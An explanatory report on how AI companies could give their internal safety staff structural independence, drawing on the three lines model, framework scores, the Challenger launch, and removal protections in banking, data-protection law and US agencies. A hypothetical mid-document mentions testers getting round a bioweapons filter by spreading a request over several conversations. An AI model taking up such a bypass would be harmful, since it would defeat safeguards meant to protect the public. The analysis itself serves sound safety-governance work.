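# Independent safety oversight inside AI companies: designs and precedents from other industries

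## Safety staff inside AI companies and what independence would mean

Companies that build the most capable AI systems employ people to find out how those systems could cause serious harm, and to advise on whether and how to release them. These people make up a company's safety function, and the person in charge of them, whatever the title, is the safety head. Their employer earns money by releasing AI models and competes with other firms to release them first. The executives who may have to hear unwelcome findings usually also control the safety staff's pay, budget and careers. Banks, nuclear plants, drug manufacturers and airlines face versions of the same conflict, and they address it largely through rules about the position of the people who do the checking.

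Structural independence means having rules on appointment, removal, money, information and reporting that prevent the people being checked from controlling the person who checks them. It depends on how the post is set up and has little to do with the character of the person in it, so even a brave safety head can lack it.

### What the safety function does and who decides

Safety staff first test models for dangerous abilities. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. Testers try to draw out a model's strongest performance, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Safety staff then judge the safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer, monitoring of users and security against theft, and advise on release.

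OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has one of the more fully described procedures. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI first runs automated tests, then studies the model more closely where needed, such as by having experts attack it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body drawn from several departments. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each and the remaining risk. The group concluded that one version of GPT-5 had reached the "High" danger threshold, so OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it.

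The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can reject them or decide without the group's participation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI.

The board of directors holds the highest authority inside a company and can replace the chief executive. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that handles one subject for the board, such as audit or risk. The chief executive runs the company day to day and answers to the board. Line management is the chain of managers, up to and including the chief executive, responsible for building, running and selling the product.

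Line managers at AI companies normally decide whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions, but the chief executive makes the final judgment on whether the risk assessment is adequate. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves each release. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body there, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. xAI, the developer of Grok, does not define in its framework who decides. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can reverse a decision, and Anthropic shares its risk reports with its board and with an outside body of trustees.

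### The three lines model

Many industries divide this kind of work by the three lines model. Operating units own the risks they create, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal audit checks both. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out what each line could look like at an AI company:

- **First line:** the researchers and managers who build the model and manage its risks. A research lead might offer a new model only through a controlled online interface, to limit misuse.
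- **Second line:** risk and compliance staff who supply expertise and challenge the first line. A risk team might write the rules for testing before release, then dispute the research lead's claim that the filters work.
- **Third line:** internal auditors, who report to the board. They might bring in a team of attackers to see whether the first two lines missed a danger.

The first two lines are part of management, and only the third is outside it. Schuett explains that a board's outside directors need such a unit as an independent ally inside the company because they work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them.

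AI safety staff do not fit neatly into this scheme. Many of them build safeguards, which is first-line work, and also judge whether those safeguards are sufficient, which is second-line work. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk both assesses and mitigates risks. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first line or the second. Someone who designs a safeguard and then evaluates it is checking their own work, even if they have direct access to the board. Schuett observed that technical safety teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and leaned against giving them second-line duties.

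In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model worked at organisations that followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. Critics of its record in banking say that some second-line staff were too close to the profit-seeking staff or lacked the skill to challenge them. Others fear that nobody feels responsible when there are several layers of checking. Second-line staff may also not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

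Regulators have nevertheless adopted the idea. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code divides responsibility for severe risks in almost the same way. Signatories name who owns the risks, make at least one member of management responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, and assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to provide assurance. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole arrangement.

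### The parts of structural independence

Independence comes in degrees and in pieces. An outsider can check each of the following separately.

| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the safety head, and whether the board must agree |
| Removal | Who can dismiss or reassign the safety head, and on what grounds |
| Money | Who sets the safety function's budget, its computing power and its staff's pay |
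| Information | Which results and documents line management must hand over, and when |
| Reporting | Who hears the findings, and whether they reach the board unedited |
| Decision rights | Whether the office advises, must give consent, or can stop a release alone |
| Personal liability | Whether a named individual answers in law for the judgment |
| Outside backing | Which regulator, court or auditor stands behind the office if the company overrides or punishes it |

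A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. In its framework, Meta promises the Director of Alignment and Risk enough people, funds and computing power for state-of-the-art work, which is more than many companies put in writing. But the Chief AI Officer is responsible for ensuring the director gets those resources, and also approves releases. If the two disagreed about a model, the director would depend for resources on the person they disagreed with.

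Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. They can choose among recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer's own conduct go to at least one board member. This arrangement protects people who report broken rules, but a safety head who believes the company has followed every rule and is still about to release something dangerous needs a different kind of protection.

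American state law has begun to provide some liability and outside backing. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework, though the duty falls on the company rather than its head of safety. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires companies to run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party.

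Independence is distinct from authority, expertise and transparency, though people often confuse them, and an office can have some of these qualities without the others. Meta's Chief AI Officer has authority over releases but also leads the company's AI work, and so is not independent of the business. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has expertise, but the leaders it advises can overrule it. Microsoft's independent internal audit covers the company's AI safety framework. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors examine AI risks or only check whether staff followed procedure, and Schuett found in 2022 that audit teams at large technology companies often neglected the risks AI poses to society. An auditor who reports directly to the board but doesn't understand biology can confirm little more than that somebody ran a bioweapons test.

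Transparency does not make safety staff independent, though it is perhaps the safeguard most easily mistaken for independence because it is the one outsiders can see. In its framework, xAI commits to publishing test results and information about its adherence to the framework and its internal use of AI, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. The Future of Life Institute found no audit function or oversight body in the same document. Publication lets outsiders object after the company has chosen what to disclose, but it does not give anyone inside the company a secure position from which to object earlier.

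### What companies had put in writing

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they identify and handle catastrophic risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-evaluation organisation METR, lists accountability among the elements the frameworks share, in the form of intentions to set up internal and external oversight. Stelling and colleagues measured how far the companies had turned those intentions into named offices.

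They scored all twelve frameworks, as these stood in late 2025, on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that a framework never mentions earns 0%, and an exemplary treatment earns 100%. Firm commitments score above phrases like "we may consider". Overall results ran from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria closest to independence came out like this:

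| Criterion | Low end | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Median 0%; eight of twelve at 0% | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% |
| Internal audit | Seven of twelve at 0% | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25% |
| Board risk committee | Nine of twelve at 10% or below | OpenAI and Naver 90%; Anthropic 25% |
| Function that challenges management | Seven of twelve at 10% or below | G42, NVIDIA and OpenAI 50% |
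| Procedure for deciding on release | Ten of twelve at 50% or above | Six companies at 75% |

Most companies had written down how they would decide on a release, but far fewer had written down who could challenge that decision from a protected position. OpenAI scored near the top for its board committee but 0% for internal audit. Its directors therefore had formal power to reverse a decision but no documented third line to tell them when to use it.

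AI companies may score poorly on some criteria, such as measuring how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody yet knows how to meet them. That explanation seems to fit governance less well. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had earned on each governance criterion and got 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in any of the four areas they studied. They suggest that risk officers, audit and board committees are mature practices, long used in banking, nuclear power and aviation, that AI companies have not adopted. The inference is reasonable, but the 75% is generous because it combines promises from different companies, some of which build less capable models and may feel little pressure to carry out what they publish. The Emirati company G42, one of the strongest performers on governance, had help from SaferAI in writing its framework, as the study discloses.

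The scores also describe documents rather than practice. A company may have strong internal checks that it never publishes, so a 0% for internal audit means only that its framework contains no such commitment. Several of the large companies certainly have internal auditors. A company may also publish commitments and ignore them. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. The scores do not measure quality either, so a company could earn full marks for hiring an auditor who is incompetent or beholden to it.

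These percentages are dated, since companies have rewritten their frameworks and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The closest comparison over time comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose panel of outside experts grades safety frameworks as a whole, including governance. Between the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the July 2026 edition, Anthropic rose from C+ to B- and Meta from D+ to C-. OpenAI stayed at C+, while Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C and xAI from D+ to D.

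The safety offices had changed less than the grades. In the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gathered up to June 2026, the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still described no internal or external audit function. Google DeepMind's framework named no executive risk officer or board risk committee, and Meta's gave the board a general oversight role without specifying any power over releases. Anthropic now requires its board and its trustees to explicitly approve a risk report when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors pose similar dangers anyway. The institute urged Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit, and urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

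## The argument for independence, premise by premise

The case for giving safety staff structural independence rests on four claims:

1. Safety staff sometimes find things that are costly for the company to act on.
2. The people who would bear that cost control the staff's careers, money and access.
3. Safety staff in that position stay silent, or managers overrule them, more often than is good.
4. Structural protection reduces this at an acceptable price.

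The first two premises mostly describe how companies work. The other two are harder to establish because they depend on how often safety staff are right and what companies give up by listening to them. People who think safety work belongs inside the teams that build the product accept the first three premises but reject the last.

### Costly findings and the people who pay for them

A safety finding costs money when the remedy is a delay, an extra safeguard or a cancelled feature. Suppose a fix would hold up a launch for 20 days at $2 million a day, and without it there is a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident. The delay costs $40 million, so it is worthwhile for society if the accident would do more than $4 billion of damage. But companies rarely pay for all the harm they cause. If this one expected to bear a tenth of it, the delay would make financial sense for the company only above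 $40 billion. For any accident between those two figures, executives who faithfully serve the company's interests will launch, and the public will be worse off. (Users lose something by waiting too, which raises the first threshold.)

Executives want to avoid disasters, but they have to weigh a delay that will certainly hurt them this month against an accident that will probably never happen. They also control the pay and prospects of the person asking for the delay.

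Two recent dismissals show how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a company has retaliated against an employee who raised concerns. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company, which he says fired him in September 2025 ahead of a planned presentation to its leaders about safety (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026, after she had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague (TechSpot, *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*), an allegation she denies (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*). Neither case proves retaliation, and in both the available accounts come from the employer's side or from the person it dismissed.

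### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and cold stiffened them, making them less able to fill gaps. The engineers did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature their data covered. NASA launched anyway, a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

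The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the decision. On a conference call, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, attacked Thiokol's advice not to launch, and one said he was "appalled". Thiokol's team went offline to confer. By Boisjoly's account, two engineers argued hard against launching and none argued for it. A senior vice president then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four Thiokol managers, including Lund, made the final decision to recommend launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

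Lund testified that he had always had to show NASA that the rocket was ready, but that night he found himself trying to prove that it wasn't. Nobody could have met that standard, because Boisjoly had no data to quantify the risk and hot gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Richard Feynman, a physicist among the investigators, pointed out that even a proof that every seal would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

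The warning never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. A Marshall manager decided not to pass the dispute upward, and four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. They also didn't know about a formal constraint on further launches, which the booster project manager had imposed after seal damage in 1985 and then waived himself for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had by then long been rejecting its engineers' judgment that the joint design was unacceptable and minimising the problem in briefings.

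NASA's safety staff took no part in any of this. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission noted that witnesses had testified for many hours without mentioning them. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. The chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's safety workforce shrank as the number of flights grew. Inspectors found one damaged or leaking ring in these joints in the first nine flights. From the tenth flight on, they found damage or leaks on more than half the missions, but no one charted the trend.

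Challenger fits the argument for independence only in part. Engineers in the line organisation saw the danger and objected, while the safety staff missed it. The safety director at another NASA center had proposed the 1983 rule change that ended the reporting of many flight safety problems to the shuttle program's managers. The outside safety panel that Congress created after a fatal fire in 1967 apparently never examined the joint. More independence would have helped these bodies only if they had also had the time and skill to look in the right place. Thiokol's engineers already knew about the danger and needed a way to get their advice past the managers who had rejected it.

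It is also a single case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Presidential commissions don't investigate launches that succeed after managers overrule a worried engineer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, journalists and academics have mostly relied on the same evidence, so the many later accounts add less confirmation than the same number of independent studies would.

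### Why employees keep quiet

Thiokol's engineers spoke up, but employees with concerns sometimes stay silent. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up at work. Most of those who had kept quiet thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were keeping quiet too.

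Interviewees could give more than one reason for staying silent. Thirty percent feared being labeled something like a "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion. For-cause removal, which allows dismissal only on listed grounds such as misconduct, would ease part of the fear of retaliation. It would do little for someone who expects colleagues to stop telling them things. A guaranteed hearing before the board might help people who think speaking up changes nothing, provided the board sometimes acts on what it hears.

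The study was small, and the volunteers knew it was about speaking up. Many of their concerns were about incompetent colleagues, clumsy procedures or pay, and staying silent once in a career is not very alarming. A safety head's job is also largely to bring bad news. Colleagues may resent the news less because they expect it, or they may come to see the whole office as troublemakers.

Morrison later worked with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan on a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. They found that a sense of powerlessness was a root cause of silence and that a supervisor's openness reduced it, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. These findings support giving safety staff some power of their own, but they equally support trying a simpler remedy first, such as appointing managers who listen.

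### When people speak and nobody acts

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents. Someone in the crew voiced a safety concern in all but two. Earlier research, much of it on imagined or simulated dangers, had suggested that people raise only about 44% of their concerns. Most responses were reasonable, but in 33 accidents crews repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. Crews also listened less well to junior members than to captains. People raised fewer concerns when listening was poor. On one flight, an engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew was trying to spot a strobe light for the landing, and the plane stalled and crashed.

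The recordings all come from accidents, so they leave out flights that a timely warning saved and can't be used to work out how often warnings succeed. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) examined 412 incidents and found that listening to concerns restored a team's awareness of its situation, which made the incident less severe.

A pilot who ignores a warning may die in the crash, so a conflict of interest can hardly explain why pilots ignore warnings. Structural independence addresses conflicts of interest, but it won't prevent inattention unless the rules also require someone to respond to the warning.

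Formal channels for speaking up have limits too. Organisations in England's National Health Service appoint guardians whom staff can approach with concerns. *Speaking up in healthcare* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) reports that the service's staff survey score for speaking up was 6.45 out of 10 in 2024, against 6.46 in 2023. The guardians have not solved the problem, though scores might have been lower without them.

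The evidence makes it very plausible that safety staff stay silent, or lose arguments they should win, often enough to matter. It doesn't give a rate, because none of these researchers counted the warnings that managers were right to reject.

### Keeping safety inside the line

The main opposing view is that companies should make safety part of line management. The people who build a product would be responsible for its safety, and specialists would work in their teams under the same bosses. Builders learn of a flaw first and can fix it while changes are still easy. A manager responsible for both meeting the launch date and preventing accidents can't dismiss safety as another department's problem. Engineers may also confide more in a specialist who helped them last month than in an inspector who arrives at the end and rejects their work. The Challenger accident gives this view some support,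 since the people who understood the seals worked in the line organization.

xAI has tried a crude version. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder, led both research and safety there until he left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Musk has defended having no separate safety team on the ground that safety is everyone's job. Former employees described safety as a "dead org" at the company, as Futurism's *Safety Last* relates. These were anonymous people who had left, and they were describing an absence of safety work, so xAI is not a fair test of embedding done well. But embedding does depend heavily on the person at the top. If that person doesn't want the work done, embedded staff have nobody else to turn to.

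Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes a second chamber of the board that would represent the whole workforce and could veto the company's main strategic decisions. She cites an open letter in which AI workers wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives. A worker veto would draw on far more knowledge than any single office has, but employees who own shares in the company also profit from its releases.

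### What separation costs

There is less evidence that separation works than that the problem exists, and the drawbacks of separation are easier to see than its benefits. Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the three lines model reduces risk, and NASA strengthened its safety organisation after Challenger yet lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

A separate office tends to learn of problems late. The Rogers Commission found that in 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent its monthly problem reports to neither the managers of the shuttle program nor the safety directorate in Houston. Safety staff who depend on goodwill for information may also stop receiving it once they have blocked something. One answer is to make reporting automatic. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or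 exceeds human abilities. The project's technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time they increased computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a listed set of abilities. Triggers like these would get documents to the safety office, but not informal remarks, such as a colleague mentioning that a test result looked odd.

Engineers may also be less careful when they think another team will catch their mistakes. Companies can guard against this by making the product team argue in writing that its model is safe and having the safety office test that argument. This keeps the burden of proof on the people who say the model is safe, as Lund was used to. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who monitor risk from the people who manage it, so that safety staff don't check their own work.

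Independent oversight can delay products, which hurts users as well as shareholders. A safety head who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a late product has reason to be too cautious. A company can reduce the delays, though not eliminate them, by reserving formal holds for a few severe dangers and letting each hold lapse after some days unless the board renews it. Where a product's worst plausible failure is mild, the oversight probably isn't worth the delay.

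Finally, a protected safety official can be wrong. The NASA safety director who cut problem reporting thought he was streamlining the system, and there is some evidence from banks that risk officers can encourage risk-taking. If nobody can remove or overrule such an official, the mistake stays in place. A sounder design lets the board overrule the safety head's decisions in writing after a hearing, while the safety head keeps the job.

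Companies can combine independence with integration. Safety specialists can work with product teams from the start of a project while a separate safety head sets their pay and promotions, and people who did not design a safeguard can judge it before release. The specialists may still come to think like the product team, but this combination looks better than either extreme because it keeps them close to the work and lets them raise warnings outside the team.

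### A dispute ten days before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a new model in ten days. The safety head's team finds that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons fails when a user spreads a request over several conversations. Fixing it would take three weeks. The head of product thinks the testers were more skilled and patient than any real attacker would be, and the chief executive has already announced the date.

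Management may be right to dispute the finding, and could refute it by repeating the test under realistic conditions or by showing that a second safeguard catches what the filter misses. It could also neutralise the finding without refuting it, in at least six ways.

| Move | At the imagined company | Real counterpart | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | The chief executive fires the safety head over an unrelated complaint | Kim's allegation against xAI | For-cause removal, with the board's consent |
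| Starve | Executives take away the computing power needed for a retest | NASA let Marshall's safety staff shrink as flights increased | Ring-fenced budget, which management cannot cut or divert at its own discretion |
| Bypass | Executives hold the launch meeting without the safety head | Nobody invited safety staff to the Challenger call | A required seat at the meeting and direct access to the board |
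| Withhold data | The product team keeps its own failed tests to itself | Marshall's problem reports did not reach the safety staff in Houston | A right to all test results by a fixed deadline |
| Reorganise | The chief executive moves the testers into the product group | NASA merged its shuttle crew safety panel into a body that dropped the panel's functions | Board consent before anyone restructures the safety function |
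| Outvote | Four product executives outvote the safety head | Four Thiokol managers overrode their engineers | A power to pause the launch until the board decides |

In most of the NASA examples, nobody seems to have tried to silence anyone. Managers thought shuttle flights had become routine and needed less checking, and they left safety staff off the call because no one thought to include them. Rules that only forbid retaliation would not have covered any of this.

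The protections also work on different timescales. A court may take years to rule on an unfair dismissal, and a budget rule matters most in the months beforehand, when the company decides how many testers to employ. Both can make the safety head more willing to write the finding down. During the ten days themselves, the safety head needs the data, a place in the meeting and a way to pause the countdown. A dedicated channel can make warnings arrive faster. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time that critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

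Suppose the company has all six protections. The safety head files the finding and pauses the launch, and the product team hands over its test results the next day. Testers from outside both groups spend three days repeating the attack. The directors then hear from the safety head in private session, with no executives in the room, and from the head of product afterwards. If the attack fails under realistic conditions, the company launches on time and the safety head stays in the job. If it succeeds, the board can wait for the fix, launch without the model's biology abilities, or launch anyway and record its reasons. None of the six protections would stop the directors from choosing badly.

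## Fixed terms and protection from removal

Dismissing a safety officer is the most direct way to neutralise their findings, and lawmakers in other fields have created four protections against it. A fixed term sets how long an appointment lasts. For-cause removal limits the reasons for ending it early. A board-consent rule allows a chief executive to propose a dismissal but requires the directors to approve it. Protection after leaving covers the months after an officer gives up the post, when the employer could otherwise retaliate.

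Fixed terms, for-cause protection and board consent each leave a gap. A four-year term gives little protection if the chief executive can end it at any time. A safety head with for-cause protection but no fixed term could stay until retirement, even if they are mediocre. Directors who must consent to a dismissal may consent for a bad reason.

### The independent-agency model

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposed giving safety teams the kind of protection that American law gave independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A president who controlled the Federal Reserve might overheat the economy before every election to get good headlines. Its governors therefore serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. Interest from government securities funds the bank, so it doesn't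 need funding from Congress.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had none of these protections when Caputo examined it in October 2024. The chief executive appointed its members and its chair after consulting the board. Membership rotated yearly, which left members little time to build up experience. OpenAI's framework gave no protection from removal to the group or to the Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks and reported to the group. If the testers saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board could overrule management, but its information came from people the chief executive had chosen.

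Caputo would have the board ratify appointments to both bodies, protect their members from removal, and pay for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. He leaves open how long a term should last, what would count as cause for removal, and who would decide. He accepts that this would slow the company down, and he thinks government regulation would still be necessary.

Yearly rotation is a bigger weakness than it appears. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson defended one-year terms for the group's leaders as a balance between "continuity of knowledge and expertise" and "fresh and timely perspectives". New people do notice things that experienced people miss. But a chief executive who dislikes an appointee can wait for the one-year term to end, which takes six months on average, instead of dismissing them.

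Relying entirely on the board is also a problem. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he was reinstated and that board was replaced. Caputo concludes that companies need protection at the level of the team as well as the board. But in his design the board ratifies the team's appointments and gives the team its authority, so a chief executive who can replace the directors can probably get around the other protections.

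### How the law protects other control officers

Governments already restrict how private companies remove people in comparable posts. Most of these rules apply to banks. Others cover data protection officers, who check that an organisation handles personal data lawfully. Others still cover two kinds of officer at German industrial plants, one for air pollution and noise and one for hazardous incidents such as explosions or toxic leaks.

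| Rule | Officer | Fixed term | Limits on removal | After the post ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Capital Requirements Directive (2013), Article 76 | Head of risk at a bank | No | Prior approval of the board in its supervisory role | No protection |
| US Comptroller of the Currency guidelines (2014) | Chief risk executive at a large national bank | No | Approval of the board or its risk committee | No protection |
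| Reserve Bank of India circular (2017) | Chief risk officer | Yes, length set by the bank | Board approval and a report to the regulator | No protection |
| Reserve Bank of India circular (2020) | Chief compliance officer | At least three years | Exceptional circumstances, board approval and advance notice to the regulator | No protection |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 38(3) | Data protection officer | No | No dismissal for doing the job | No protection |
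| German Federal Data Protection Act | Data protection officer, where the law requires one | No | Just cause | One year |
| German Federal Immission Control Act | Pollution-control and hazardous-incident officers | No | Just cause for dismissing the employee, though not for withdrawing the appointment | One year |

The European and American bank rules specify who decides whether to remove a head of risk, but not what reasons are acceptable. In the EU, a head of risk "shall not be removed without prior approval" of the board in its supervisory role. The American guidelines give the board or its risk committee "all decisions regarding the appointment or removal" of a chief risk executive. Heads of internal audit often have a similar safeguard. Leaving the reasons open seems sensible for a post that consists largely of judgment, because directors can reasonably lose confidence in someone's judgment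 without being able to prove neglect. But it also allows a board that sides with the chief executive to remove the officer for giving a correct warning at an inconvenient time.

Under the Indian central bank's rules, unlike the other two, a bank that removes its chief risk officer early must tell the regulator, and a listed bank must also tell the stock exchange. Someone outside the bank then knows about the removal and can ask why. This takes almost no effort, and an AI company could adopt part of it immediately by promising to announce publicly if its safety head leaves early, with statements from both the company and the safety head.

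The GDPR bars an employer from dismissing or penalising a data protection officer "for performing his tasks", but the employer can still dismiss the officer for another reason, or use one as a pretext. German law closes most of that gap by requiring just cause for any dismissal, meaning facts serious enough to let an employer end the contract without notice.

The Leistritz case involved both standards. In February 2018, Leistritz, a German company, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer as well. That July it gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource both jobs. German courts held the dismissal invalid because a reorganisation is not just cause. The company's appeal raised the question of whether Germany could protect an officer from dismissal for reasons unrelated to her data protection work, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could.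 But it added that national protection must not keep in post an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job.

The ruling matters for AI companies because the employer had a plausible business reason for the dismissal. Under the GDPR alone, the officer would have had to show that the restructuring was a pretext for punishing her, but the German rule did not require her to prove anything about her employer's motives. The drawback is that a company may have to keep paying an officer whose work it has decided in good faith to outsource.

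Germany's plant officers have a more modest protection. The company can revoke the appointment, but for a year afterwards it can't dismiss the former officer from their ordinary job without just cause. This suits people who hold a safety post alongside other work, as many researchers at AI companies might. It does less for a full-time safety head with no other job to return to, who would need something like a year's pay, continued vesting of shares and freedom to speak. Until Vox reported on the practice in May 2024, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

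### Inspectors general and the value of notice

Inspectors general in the US government have a role much like that of a safety head at an AI company. Each works inside a department, audits and investigates it, and reports unwelcome results. The law gives them no fixed term and no list of permitted grounds for dismissal. The president can remove them but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and substantive reasons.

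On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general without that notice. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and that the dismissals included all but two of the inspectors general in cabinet departments. The White House called the fired officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (GovExec, 2025).

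Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. They asked for emergency relief on February 14, and Judge Ana Reyes refused it the same day (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*). In September, eight months after the firings, she ruled that the president had broken the law, writing, "That much is obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025). But she did not reinstate them. The president could have dismissed them again by following the correct procedure, so their only certain loss was a month in the job, and she ruled that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case.

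A notice rule therefore protected these officials for at most the length of the notice, and the remedy came too late to help. An AI company might release several models in eight months. If a company wants a notice period to protect its safety head, the terms of appointment have to state that a dismissal takes effect only after the notice has run and the board has voted, and that the safety head keeps their access and powers until then.

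### What the Supreme Court left of the model

Caputo had cited as examples the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended protection from removal at one of these agencies and upheld it at the other.

FTC commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported it. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to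 one president, who answers to voters for how officials use it and so must be free to remove those officials.

The ruling concerns the separation of powers, so it doesn't bind companies, and directors can offer a safety head any contract they like. But its argument about accountability also applies to companies. A chief executive might fairly object to answering for the conduct of somebody they can't dismiss. The usual reply is that the safety head still answers to the board, which stands above both of them. The Supreme Court warned, however, that freeing officials from presidential control often produces only "increased subservience to congressional direction". Similarly, a safety head whom only the board can remove will pay close attention to what directors want, and some directors represent investors.

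By contrast, *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, upheld for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The majority relied mainly on the long history of central banks free of political control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), courts can review whether the president had cause. The governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing, before the removal takes effect. A court can also order that the governor stay in office while the case continues, as it did for Cook. The justices did not decide whether the mortgage allegation was true or would be sufficient cause.

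Cook kept working while her case went on, but the inspectors general remained out of their jobs even after a court ruled in their favour. Slaughter had also won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court kept her out of office while it considered the case. The rule about who holds the post during a dispute may therefore matter more to a protected official than the rule that decides the dispute.

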